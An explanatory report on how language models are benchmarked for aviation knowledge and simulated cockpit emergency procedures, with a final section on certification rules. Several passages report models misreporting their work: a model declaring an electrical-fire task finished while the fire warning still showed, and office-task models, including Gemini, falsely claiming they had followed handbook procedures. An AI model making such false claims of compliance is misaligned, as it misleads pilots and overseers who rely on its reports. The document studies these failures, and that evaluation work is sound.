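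MITRE's main finding is that general-purpose models struggle with aviation tasks unless the prompt is clearly structured and includes worked examples. Without these, the models often produce long or badly formatted answers. The finding is partly about format, because a model that gives the right runway in the middle of a paragraph fails a test requiring an exact match, even though a pilot could still read the answer.

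For summaries, ALUE uses a language model as judge. According to MITRE's *Summarization*, the judge splits each summary into separate claims. A claim is strong if the reference summary supports it, weak if only the original report does, and incorrect if neither does. With the default settings,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{strong}+0.5\times\text{weak}-0.1\times\text{incorrect}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

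One of MITRE's examples is a report of a Cessna 172 that landed in a field after engine trouble on a training flight. Neither occupant was hurt. Suppose a summary correctly gives the aircraft, the field, the engine trouble and the training flight, but says both occupants were injured. With a penalty of 0.1 for the false claim, its precision is (4 − 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.78, which is fairly high even though the summary reverses the most important fact. The developer can change the weights, and a false emergency step would need a much heavier penalty.

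MITRE plans harder tasks in which a model must consult an aircraft manual to find the correct flap and thrust settings for particular conditions. These tasks would test for the kind of mistake Claude made with the Beech G36's flaps.

### Maintenance and aircraft design

Many maintenance questions, like questions about a pilot's handbook, have answers that apply to only one type of aircraft. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) contains seven kinds of maintenance task, including 7,969 multiple-choice questions. Most of these questions concern eight aircraft types, from the Airbus A320 to small business jets. One question is where a particular electrical control component is installed, with four locations to choose from.

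The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, scored 68.9%, and the second, Kimi-K2, scored 65.7%. With about 7,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about one percentage point either side, so the three-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Scores differed widely between aircraft. The same Qwen3 model scored 82.5% on the A320's mechanical systems and 54.4% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. No model reached 60% on the Hawker, so the overall score would badly mislead a technician working on one. Airlines fly thousands of A320s, so there is probably far more text about them for models to learn from.

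Telling a model to reason before answering hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised the score of another Qwen3 model of the same size from 62.04% to 62.22%. (Their results table gives 63.84% without reasoning, but its separate results for each aircraft fit the 62.04% figure.) They suspect the cause is gaps in the models' knowledge, which makes sense because a model can't work out by reasoning alone where a manufacturer chose to install a component.

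#### Matching a fault to the manual

In another CAMB task, a model decides whether a fault matches an entry from a fault isolation manual, which technicians use to trace faults. A quarter of the pairs in the dataset match. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues paired faults with incorrect entries that closely resembled the right ones.

A program that always answered "no match" would therefore score 75%. Eight of the 13 models scored less than that on this direct test of telling similar procedures apart, and the worst scored 41.6%. Even if that model rejected every genuine pair, at least a third of its answers must have accepted a wrong entry.

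Zhang and colleagues also tested eight retrieval encoders. Using similarity alone to answer the multiple-choice questions, the encoders scored between 28% and 32%, slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An encoder can find text about the right component, but similarity to the question barely helps it identify which statement is true.

#### Open questions

CAMB includes 202 questions without answer options. OpenAI's GPT-4o marks each answer, giving two points if it covers the core of the reference answer, one if it covers part and none otherwise. The leading Qwen3 model earned 61.9% of the available points. Claude Opus 4 earned 44.8%, compared with 63.8% on multiple choice. This drop doesn't measure how much the options helped, because the multiple-choice questions are different ones. Measuring that would require asking the same questions with and without options.

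The marking is poorly suited to detecting hallucinations. GPT-4o is instructed to score only how much of the reference answer the model's answer covers, with no deduction for false additions. An answer that gives the correct tightening torque but adds an invented step could therefore receive full marks.

For *AeroEngQA*, Silva, Marsh and colleagues (2024) wrote a small set of high-quality questions about aircraft design. They compared asking each question alone, adding extra material to the prompt, and using retrieval. They assessed the accuracy and simplicity of the answers qualitatively, which suits open design questions better than a percentage does. The name of one data file refers to unanswerable questions that need several steps, which can show whether a model responds that it has no answer. The closest equivalent in Pre-Flight is the answer choice "no suitable option".

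### Official pilot examinations

A pilot's official knowledge test seems an obvious measure for a model because the regulator sets its standard, and several benchmarks contain similar material. Pre-Flight's American questions come partly from training material for US aviation jobs, and CAMB includes questions from maintenance licensing examinations. *AeroCopilotBench* used Claude to write questions from FAA manuals, the AIM, 14 CFR and aircraft handbooks. None of these benchmarks is an official pilot test taken under official conditions, and neither was the refresher-course quiz that Greenspun gave to ChatGPT.

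Passing such a test would mean less for a model than for a student. With the FAA's pass mark of 70%, 31 of the 44 models would pass Pre-Flight as a whole. However, the models averaged 47% on its questions about American rules, or about 61% excluding the eight questions that every model failed and the four with missing figures.

A student can pass the knowledge test with 70%, but under 14 CFR 61.39, an instructor must certify before the practical test that the student has since shown satisfactory knowledge of the subjects they got wrong. A model that passes with 70% will keep giving the wrong answers until someone retrains it or supplies the right document.

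### Does an aviation model answer better?

Pre-Flight's table of 44 models does not include AviationGPT or AviationLLM. It also omits their base models (LLaMA-2, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B), so even an indirect comparison is impossible. The models tested on CAMB are general-purpose too.

To find out whether aviation training helps, researchers need to test a model before and after the training, each time with and without retrieval, and to test a current general-purpose model in the same two ways. These invented scores show why each part matters:

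| Invented example | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 80% |
| The same model after aviation training | 68% | 82% |
| Current general-purpose model | 80% | 91% |

In this example, aviation training adds eight percentage points when the model answers without documents but only two when it has them, because the documents supply most of what the training taught. If a developer published only the 60% and 68% in the first column, the case for aviation training would appear strong, but an airline that saw the whole table would use the general-purpose model with retrieval.

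The airline might still prefer a smaller model that runs on its own computers, so that its private manuals stay there. That is a good reason to choose a local model, but not necessarily one trained on aviation. The Qwen3.5 model that scored 77.3% in Pre-Flight had no aviation training and ran on two desktop-sized machines.

All the versions would need the same questions, documents, search program and instructions. The instructions matter because MITRE found with ALUE that structured prompts and worked examples significantly improve models' performance. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish real differences from chance. If only one of two models is right on a fifth of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about $\sqrt{0.2/300}$, or 2.6 percentage points, so the scores would have to differ by more than about five points. With 7,000 questions, a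 difference of about one point would be enough.

Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. Wang and colleagues and the developers of AviationLLM both left out the original models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Requirements Question Answering* compares five open models with and without retrieval on 6,696 question-and-answer pairs about aerospace software requirements. It covers both columns of the table but doesn't measure the effect of aviation training, because all five are mainstream models.

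AviationCopilot may be the most relevant system. Zhuorui Zhang and six co-authors described it in the journal *Advanced Engineering Informatics* in 2026 as a language model copilot inspired by how human pilots train. *AeroCopilotBench* attributes to them a test called OpenAviation, which consists of questions and answers without a working cockpit. *AeroCopilotBench* reports no OpenAviation scores, and several searches found none elsewhere, so it is unclear whether AviationCopilot outperforms the model it was built on or a current general-purpose model.

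There is some reason to expect general-purpose models to answer questions about published rules better than aviation models do. Llama 3 8B, which is about the size of AviationGPT's smallest versions and newer than their starting models, scored 66.0% on Pre-Flight, nearly 17 points below GPT-5.5. An aviation model of that size would have to make up that difference through its extra training, and AviationGPT's training was probably too light for that. Developers would also have to keep improving their model, because the best general-purpose score rose by eight points in 15 months.

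Training models on aviation text could help more with unusual aircraft and private documents. The low scores on the Hawker 800XP suggest that general-purpose training text contains too little about it. However, giving a general-purpose model the Hawker's manuals may work better than training a smaller model on them, and none of these studies compared the two.

### How far to trust the scores

#### Questions in the training data

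A model may have seen a test's questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Pre-Flight has been in a public collection since March 2025, and users had downloaded its questions more than 11,000 times by June 2026. Brooker and Hughes accept that they cannot rule out contamination, and suggest it may help explain why even small, old models do well on widely published safety material.

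Developers want a model to learn a rule from 14 CFR and then answer questions about it. Contamination is a problem when the model has memorised a question and its answer and would fail if someone reworded the question. Pre-Flight's answer key is wrong on two of its 300 questions, and nearly all the models chose the legally correct option on those two. Models that had memorised the key would have repeated its mistakes, so this is evidence against widespread memorisation of those two questions, though not of the other 298.

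Contamination would inflate the models' scores, so it can't explain why they fall short of the experts. It could explain some of the apparent progress, because models trained after March 2025 are more likely than earlier ones to have had the questions in their training data. Brooker and Hughes are preparing a harder set that they will keep private. A much lower score on private questions than on public ones of similar difficulty would be good evidence of contamination.

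#### Wrong keys

Faults in the American questions lower every model's score, but not by enough to explain the full gap between the models and the experts. All 31 models, including GPT-5.5, got the same nine questions wrong. If GPT-5.5 received credit for those nine and for the four with missing figures, its score would be at most 87%, compared with the experts' 95%.

Errors in the answer key can also raise the models' scores. If a key records a common misconception and the models share it, they are all marked right and nobody has a reason to recheck the question. Brooker and Hughes found their errors by inspecting the questions that models failed most, so their check would have missed errors of this kind. They and another expert checked only some of the answers against the sources. *AeroCopilotBench* compares how fully aviation tests give an authoritative source for each question, and rates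 Pre-Flight, CAMB, AeroEngQA and OpenAviation as doing so only in part. Citing the exact paragraph and its date beside each answer would let anyone check the answer and see when a rule change had made it obsolete.

#### AI judges

Pre-Flight is a multiple-choice test, so its software can mark answers by comparing letters, which avoids the inconsistency of AI judges. However, it tests only whether a model can recognize the correct answer. CAMB and ALUE ask models to write answers, as a pilot's question would, and use a language model to mark many of them. MITRE recommends using a different model as the judge to reduce bias, although its quick-start example uses GPT-4o mini both to answer and to judge.

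Many rules can be tested with open questions that simple software can mark. For example, a test can ask for the night fuel reserve in minutes without giving options, so that the model has to produce the figure, and the software can check for 45. Software this simple can't mark an explanation or a full emergency procedure. If an automated judge marks those answers, people should mark at least a sample of them too, to see how often the judge is wrong.

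#### The experts' 95%

Pre-Flight's least reliable figure is its human score, which comes from visitors to an exhibition stand at Airspace World 2025, an air traffic management trade show, who chose to answer some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. Brooker and Hughes call the result indicative and don't give the number of people or answers. If 38 of 40 answers had been right, for example, the 95% interval for the human score would run from about 83% to 99%. GPT-5.5's interval reaches 87%, so on those assumptions it would be uncertain whether there was any gap between people and the model.

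No professional knows every part of aviation. A dispatcher might do badly on cone placement and a ramp worker on dispatch rules, so an average of 95% across all 300 questions may be more than any one person would achieve. But people can usually tell when a question is outside their field, and they look the answer up or ask a colleague.

A fair baseline would have people in the relevant jobs answer the full set of questions under the same conditions as the models. Pilots can also look up night fuel requirements in 14 CFR instead of asking a chatbot, so a second group should answer with the regulations and handbooks in front of them, and testers should record how long each of that group's answers takes.

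## Tests of carrying out emergency procedures

A pilot who can recite an emergency checklist may still skip a step under pressure, do two steps in the wrong order, or carry it out correctly on one flight but not the next. Knowledge tests such as Brooker and Hughes's Pre-Flight can't detect these errors, because each question is answered and marked separately.

Real accidents show why completeness and order matter. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes an engine fire in which the pilot did not complete some items on the manufacturer's checklist. A shut-off valve stayed open, and fuel kept feeding the fire. In a 1994 accident that the NTSB investigated, the pilot of a twin-engined Piper shut off the fuel to a burning engine, then moved the mixture and propeller controls in a different order from the owner's manual. The propeller did not feather (turn its blades edge-on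 to the air to reduce drag). The aircraft kept descending even with the other engine at full power, and the pilot had to land in a field.

### A simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench*, from Beihang University in Beijing, tests whether language models can carry out emergency procedures. The researchers wrote 73 tasks from two aircraft handbooks. Thirty-six tasks concern the Cessna 172S, which has one engine and fixed landing gear, and 37 concern the Piper PA-44-180, which has two engines and retractable gear. The emergencies include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that won't extend.

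The model acts as the second crew member and works the switches while an imaginary captain flies. It has software tools for listing the controls, reading an instrument, setting a switch and declaring the task finished. Other tools supply weather, NOTAMs, performance figures, 14 CFR and the AIM. The model has no tool for looking up the emergency procedures and is instructed to recall them.

Some facts about the aircraft, such as whether a fire is still burning, are hidden, and the model can't change them directly. It has to set the right switches before the simulator puts the fire out. The simulator also records all safety violations, such as restoring electrical power during a fire, but doesn't show them to the model. Moving the switch back later does not erase the violation. The tasks contain 259 safety rules, and the researchers traced each one to a passage in a handbook. They accept any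 order of steps that breaks no rule and produces the required results.

Before using a task, the researchers checked that a program that did nothing scored zero on it and that a program following the handbook got full marks.

### Two measures of success

Each task has a set of goals for the final state of the aircraft. Some are critical, meaning that the procedure has failed in its main purpose without them. A run counts as a success only if it meets every goal, critical or not, and breaks no safety rule at any point. Let $s_{i,e}$ be 1 if run $e$ of task $i$ is a success and 0 otherwise. With $N$ tasks and $n$ runs of each, the safety-gated success rate is

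$$\text{SR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^{n}s_{i,e}.$$

Here $N$ is 73 and $n$ is 3, so each model has 219 runs. The second measure, written pass^3, is the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed:

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum 3}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,1}\,s_{i,2}\,s_{i,3}.$$

A task with two successes and one failure adds two thirds to the first sum and nothing to the second. The second measure is closer to what a pilot needs, because the assistant gets only one attempt in an emergency.

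### Results for 12 models

The table shows seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes | Runs with no safety rule broken | Critical goals met, other goals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% | 39.3% |
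| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% | 38.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 13 percentage points, partly because some kinds of emergency have more tasks than others. If all 12 kinds count equally, the lead shrinks to about seven points (65.6% against 58.8%). None of the 12 models tested are from Anthropic, and newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon may do better.

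In two thirds of the failed runs (1,068 of 1,604 across all the models), the model met every critical goal but left some other part of the procedure undone. Another 516 runs missed a critical goal, and 20 met every goal but broke a safety rule.

The success rate counts a run as failed whether the model's omission was trivial or dangerous. For example, a model fails the electrical-fire task if it leaves the cabin heat off after the fire is out, which many pilots would consider harmless. GPT-5.6-sol met every critical goal in 54 of its 60 failed runs, so its 72.6% success rate understates how often it dealt with the main problem. But a high score for the main steps alone would not be reassuring either, because in the engine fire investigated by the ATSB, the unfinished items left fuel flowing to the flames.

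#### The same task, a different result

GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks. If each run had a 72.6% chance of success whatever the task, the expected number would be only 28 (38%). The higher result means that the model is reliable on some emergencies and unreliable on others. On at least 21 of the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Two models with the same success rate can also differ in consistency and safety. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of runs. Qwen was more consistent, succeeding in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks, compared with 42.5% for Gemini. But Qwen broke a safety rule in about one run in ten, while Gemini did so in one of its 219 runs.

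The researchers also checked whether a model that omitted a step had carried it out in another run of the same task. GPT-5.6-sol had done so for 22 of its 25 recorded omissions. Across the models, the share ranged from 44% to 89%. Many omissions therefore can't be explained by a model never having learned the step.

### A fire that was still burning

The electrical-fire tasks were among the hardest. Nine of the 12 models failed every run, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 14 of 30. Cessna's *Model 172S NAV III GFC 700 AFCS* (2007), the handbook behind these tasks, starts the procedure with seven steps:

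1. Switch off the standby battery.
2. Switch off the master switch, which controls the main battery and the alternator.
3. Close the cabin vents to avoid draughts.
4. Turn off the cabin heat and air.
5. Use the fire extinguisher, if there is one.
6. Switch off both avionics switches, which power the radios and displays.
7. Switch off everything else except the engine's ignition.

The pilot then has to make sure the fire is out before opening the vents to clear the smoke. If the flight needs electricity to reach an airport, the pilot checks the circuit breakers and turns the power back on.

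In one run, DeepSeek-V4-pro left out the first step, writing that the standby battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". It completed the other six steps correctly. In the real aircraft, an armed standby battery takes over automatically when the main supply falls below 20 volts and can power essential equipment for at least half an hour. Turning off the master switch would therefore leave some of the wiring live.

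The simulator kept the fire burning. The model checked the warning display five times, and each time the display showed "ELECTRICAL FIRE". The model treated the warning as one that "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the vents and turned the master switch and both avionics switches back on, breaking safety rules five times. It reported the task finished while the warning was still showing.

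The model may have made the first mistake because it learned mostly from text about older Cessna 172s. Cessna's electrical-fire checklist for one of these, the 172P, starts with the master switch and has no standby battery among its first steps. In another electrical-fire run, the same DeepSeek model made the opposite mistake and left the standby battery off when restoring power. Its stated reason was that switching the battery off "was part of the electrical fire procedure".

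Dismissing the warning as left over from an earlier fault is harder to excuse. Some warning lights do stay on after the fault has gone, but the model had no evidence that this had happened, and the handbook requires certainty before the vents open. Qwen3.7-max made the same mistake in one of its runs.

The simulation is simpler than a real fire in two ways. According to Cessna, the first sign of an electrical fire is usually the smell of burning insulation, but the model gets an unambiguous message in words. A real fire might also have gone out once the master switch was off, depending on which wire was burning. Missing the step might then have done no harm, but a crew that restored power without checking would still be taking a serious risk.

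### Sensible reasons that contradict the handbook

To find out why models fail, the researchers read all 557 failed runs by four models that show their reasoning: Qwen3.7-max, DeepSeek-V4-pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B. The most common problem, in 54.4% of these runs, was inconsistency, such as leaving out a step that the model had performed in another run, with no explanation. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for doing something that conflicted with the handbook. Five of these reasons came up in at least three of the four models:

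| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What the models did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna electrical fire | Keep the vents closed until the fire is out | Opened them early | To clear the smoke |
| Cessna electrical fire, after it is out | Turn the heat, standby battery and avionics back on if the flight needs power | Left some of them off | Isolation is safer after a fire |
| Cessna high voltage or alternator failure | Switch off the first avionics switch | Left it on | The crew needs radios and navigation |
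| Piper engine fire | Open the cowl flap on the burning engine | Closed it | To starve the fire of air |
| Piper propeller turning too fast | Reduce power and airspeed, and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The speed control has failed |

A cowl flap is a small door in the engine's covering that lets cooling air out. During a fire, the handbook from Piper (1995) has the pilot open it and, if the fire persists, fly faster to try to blow it out. Closing the flap sounds right because fires need oxygen, and Qwen3.7-max mistakenly closed it for that reason in 11 of its 12 runs, Kimi-K2.6 in ten and DeepSeek-V4-pro in eight. Asking any of these models again would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

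This step may be hard to score. Piper's explanation of an engine failure during take-off tells the pilot to close the cowl flap on the dead engine, and the fire checklist ends by referring the pilot to the general procedure for securing a dead engine. A model could be using a step that is correct for a different emergency, although these models' stated reason was to starve the fire.

The propeller case is a better example of a correct diagnosis leading to the wrong action. The models concluded that the governor, which controls the propeller's speed, had failed. The handbook also gives this as the usual cause, but the remedy is to manage the propeller's speed with the throttle and a lower airspeed. Three of the four models responded to the diagnosis by shutting the engine down in all six of their runs, which would needlessly leave a real crew with one engine.

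The reason for leaving the avionics on during an electrical fault also does not account for a step in Cessna's handbook. The pilot selects the first radio and navigation receiver before turning off the second avionics switch, so the crew can still communicate and navigate.

#### Do better models avoid these errors?

The five shared misconceptions occur in four kinds of emergency, covered by 20 tasks. The researchers compared these tasks with 20 control tasks that were equally hard for the four weakest models, which succeeded in about 5% of runs on both sets. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the tasks with shared misconceptions and 80% on the controls. Across all 12 models, a 10-point rise in overall success rate was associated with a rise of about 14 points on the controls but only 4 on the tasks with shared misconceptions.

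Counts of individual errors also show that the stronger of the four models forgot fewer steps but reasoned their way out of the right step about as often. Unmet goals and broken safety rules for which the model gave no reason fell from 526 in the weakest model to 114 in the strongest, while those with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164.

This is good evidence that general improvement reduces shared misconceptions less than it reduces forgetfulness, but it does not prove that the misconceptions caused GPT-5.6-sol's low score. The researchers read the reasoning of four other models, but not of that one. The length of the procedure may explain part of the gap, since half of the 20 tasks are electrical fires, with a checklist of up to 14 steps. On Piper engine fires, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only one run of 12, while Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in eight.

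### Knowing the answers and doing the steps

The researchers also gave six of the models the benchmark's 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation, which Claude had written. The models scored between 74% and 89%. The same six succeeded in 12% to 59% of their cockpit runs and ranked in a different order. Qwen3.5-397B scored about as well as DeepSeek-V4-pro on the questions but succeeded in 18.7% of its cockpit runs, compared with 46.1% for DeepSeek-V4-pro.

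Other tests suggest the same. A compressed version of Qwen3.5-122B scored within six points of the best model on Pre-Flight, but the full version came last in the cockpit test, 60 points behind the top model.

Part of the drop occurs because every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 89% of the time, independently, will complete a 14-step procedure without error only 20% of the time, since $0.89^{14}\approx0.20$. At 95% per step, the figure is only 49%. A low success rate may therefore reflect ordinary gaps in knowledge, and does not need a special explanation such as an inability to use tools.

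The two tests also cover different material. The questions span eight areas of aviation knowledge, so a model could do well on regulations and weather without knowing how to put out a fire in a Cessna 172S. A cleaner comparison would ask each model about the exact steps in the tasks, such as whether the standby battery should be on or off during an electrical fire. If a model answered correctly but still left the battery armed in the simulator, it would clearly have failed to carry out a step it knew. The current comparison shows that a general knowledge score is a poor guide to which model will perform an emergency procedure best.

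### Would the handbook's text have helped?

The main objection to *AeroCopilotBench* is that the models had to work from memory. The 172S handbook must be in the aircraft and available to the pilot at all times. Pilots are meant to memorise the most urgent steps, which Cessna prints in bold, and can read the rest. The models therefore faced a harder task than a pilot would, and a harder one than an assistant like LeRAAT, which Schlichting and colleagues designed to retrieve procedures from the aircraft's manuals. The benchmark also has no scores for human pilots, with or without the checklist, so nobody can say how far 72.6% is from a competent crew's score.

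The objection is strongest for forgotten steps. If a model performs a step in one run and omits it in the next, a written list would probably prevent the omission. The objection also applies somewhat to the shared misconceptions, because a model that could read "Cowl Flap (Affected Engine)" followed by "OPEN" would have to contradict the text to close the flap. It is much weaker for the fire warning, which the DeepSeek model read five times and explained away.

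Evidence from office work suggests that supplying the text would not be enough. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 65 tasks in fictional companies, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Software checked whether the models had done everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of its trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5% at its highest reasoning setting. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading models' scores, so there too the models often did most of the task but left something out.

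Some of the errors closely resemble those in the cockpit. One handbook required staff to stop if a patient's laboratory results were more than six months old. The results were one day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the case to the insurer without opening the results, then reported that it had processed the case "strictly" according to the procedure. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed trial, the model finished by confidently claiming that it had complied. A pilot who relied on a model's report that the checklist was complete could be badly misled.

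An aircraft checklist should be easier to follow than a company handbook because it fits on a page or two and has few exceptions. The office results therefore don't show how much a checklist would raise the scores in *AeroCopilotBench*, but they make it unlikely that a checklist would eliminate every failure.

Researchers could find out why models fail by running the same 73 tasks in three ways. In the first, the model works from memory, as it does now. In the second, it has the correct checklist in its instructions. In the third, it has to find the checklist in a library that also contains handbooks for similar aircraft, such as the 172P. Suppose a model succeeded in 60% of runs from memory, 90% with the right checklist and 75% with the library. Poor recall would then lower the success rate by 30 percentage points, and having to search would lower it by 15. In the 10% of runs that failed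 even with the right checklist, the model would have failed to follow a procedure it could read. A developer would then know whether to work on the search program or the model.

Such a test should also time the models. *AeroCopilotBench* limits each run to 48 turns and reports that GPT-5.6-sol used about 13 turns and 51 tool calls on average, but gives no times in seconds. Looking up a checklist adds a delay, which matters more after an engine failure on take-off than in cruise.

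Testing more types of aircraft would also be worthwhile, since results from two light aircraft may not apply to a jet. Writing the rules by hand is slow, but software could help. *MANTRA* (2026) generates compliance checks from written manuals, including cabin-crew procedures for galley fires and rapid decompression.

### Predicting the flight path

*AeroCopilotBench* leaves the flying to a human, and other research suggests that this is sensible. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 708 segments of real flights in light aircraft. Each model received the aircraft's recent positions and had to predict its next position and attitude, the angle at which it was flying. In a closer comparison, a specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.01, against 11 to 14 for the language models. The language models' errors were largest in the climb and on approach.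 Prompting them to reason through the physics before answering reduced violations of safety limits by about a quarter. Accuracy makes up 60% of the benchmark's overall score. The other 40% is for following instructions, which means giving a complete, valid prediction in the right format, so a high score is not evidence that a model could keep an aircraft safe.

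## What aviation regulators require of such systems

Before a system enters service, its designer has to show that it meets a set of requirements, which become stricter as the potential harm from a failure increases. In aviation, this evidence is called assurance. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) defines safety assurance as all the activities and records that provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". A manufacturer that wanted to install a language model in a cockpit would need this evidence, and a good benchmark score alone would not provide it.

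### Failure classes

Safety engineers ask what would happen if each function of a system failed, and they place each failure in one of five classes. The class determines how often the failure may happen and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software, on a scale from level A to level E. The table gives the usual limits for airliners, which American and European guidance share, and the FAA's traditional limits for small single-engined piston aeroplanes:

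| Class | Typical effect | Software level, airliner | Limit per flight hour, airliner | Limit per flight hour, small piston aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with deaths | A | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
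| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D | 1 in 1,000, for reference | 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | None | E | None | None |

DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

One device can have failures in several severity classes. If an emergency assistant goes blank, the pilot still has the handbook, so the failure may be minor. If it gives the electrical-fire procedure for a failed alternator, a lone pilot could lose the lights and radios at night, and an assessor might class that failure as major or hazardous. Misleading information is often worse than missing information, which is a reason to prefer a system that declines to answer when unsure.

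### Errors per question and failures per flight hour

A test score such as Pre-Flight's counts right answers per question, while the limits in the table count failures per hour of flight. To convert one into the other, an assessor also needs to know how often pilots ask questions and how often a wrong answer leads to the harm in question:

$$\text{rate per flight hour}=q\times e\times h.$$

Here $q$ is the number of questions per flight hour, $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, and $h$ is the share of wrong answers that lead to the harm. As an invented example, suppose a pilot asks one question every 100 flight hours, 5% of the answers are wrong, and one wrong answer in 1,000 ends in a crash. The rate is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001, or one crash in two million flight hours. That is half the limit for the small piston aeroplane but 500 times the limit for the airliner. To meet the airliner's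 limit, the model could get at most one answer in 10,000 wrong.

Testers would struggle to demonstrate an error rate that low. If a model answers $n$ independent questions without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. They would therefore need about 30,000 correct answers in a row. A perfect score on Pre-Flight's 300 questions would show only that the rate was below about 1%. The questions would also have to resemble the ones pilots ask.

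Regulators do not normally ask manufacturers to prove a failure rate for software. A worn part fails at random, but a programming error produces the same fault whenever the same conditions arise, so the guidance relies instead on the objectives for each software level. Language models can fail in both ways, because they may give different answers from one attempt to the next but can also repeat the same mistake, as several did with the cowl flap in simulated engine fires.

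### Which uses need approval

Equipment installed in an aircraft is part of its approved design. According to the roadmap, an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be recertified before it can incorporate AI.

An electronic flight bag (EFB) is a tablet or similar device that replaces paper charts, manuals and performance tables. American airlines need FAA authorisation to use one, but the FAA does not certify EFB software the way it certifies avionics. Its guidance restricts EFB applications to those whose failure would have a minor effect or none. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, sets the same limit, and European airlines need approval from EASA or their national authority for applications whose failure would have a minor effect. Private pilots can generally use an EFB without approval.

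A model that finds pages in a manual could plausibly stay within that limit, but it is harder to see how one that writes its own emergency steps could. One counterargument is that regulators accept take-off calculators as EFB applications, even though a wrong take-off speed can cause an accident. For these calculators, regulators rely partly on crew procedures, such as having both pilots do the calculation separately. An airline could propose the same safeguard for a language model, but two pilots who ask the same model may well get the same wrong answer.

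The FAA approves airlines' training programmes and the courses of flight schools certificated under part 141 of its regulations. Independent instructors under part 61 do not need approval for their syllabus. An airline that made a chatbot part of its approved course would have to show the FAA that the course still met the requirements, but a trainee does not need permission to ask ChatGPT about the same lesson at home.

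EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, suggested a test for whether an AI tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification, which is formal evidence that the tool is fit for the job. The tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, a tool that generates lessons may not need qualification if an instructor compares every lesson with the regulations. The studies of automation bias are a reason to ask for proof that such checking happens.

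Study apps and public chatbots need no aviation approval. The American rule on portable electronic devices, 14 CFR 91.21, covers interference with the aircraft's systems, not the accuracy of an app's answers. The law instead regulates the user, by requiring examinations and making the pilot in command responsible for the flight. The approval system therefore does not cover a student learning the wrong night fuel reserve from a phone or a private pilot asking a tablet about an electrical failure, even though the second use is safety-critical.

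Two American policies on AI cover only the issuing agencies' own use of it, so they do not apply to these users. The FAA's interim policy, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), applies to FAA employees and contractors, according to the text of the notice (FAA, *Generative AI Tools and Services*). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) limited its August policy to internal uses by its own staff. Pilots and instructors are more likely to encounter the FAA's advice through the FAASTeam's sessions on AI.

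### The FAA's roadmap and what followed

The July 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A learned system can go through assurance before it is used, but so must every new version. PilotGPT's maker advertises daily retraining, which would be very hard to reconcile with that requirement if the product were installed avionics. Replacing documents in a library could be easier, since operators already update navigation databases every 28 days without recertifying the software that reads them.

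Conventional assurance depends on traceability. Engineers link each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft has to do. A trained model lacks those links because nobody can identify which weights implement a particular requirement. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they specify results and leave the method open, but it considers the existing guidance on software inadequate.

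The FAA's roadmap presents language models mainly as tools for engineers. They might help write and test software or find gaps in safety reports, although the FAA warns that they can generate "spurious or hallucinatory material". The FAA also objects to describing software as a colleague. It says AI "cannot be a copilot" because responsibility has to stay with people and companies, and because a pilot who expects human behaviour may misjudge how the software will fail.

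The FAA planned to issue a draft policy statement and a memo on certifying AI at the end of 2024, followed in early 2026 by position papers on particular uses. It gave no date for advisory circulars. It thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, which could mean that the agency had finished the AI documents or that it had yet to publish them.

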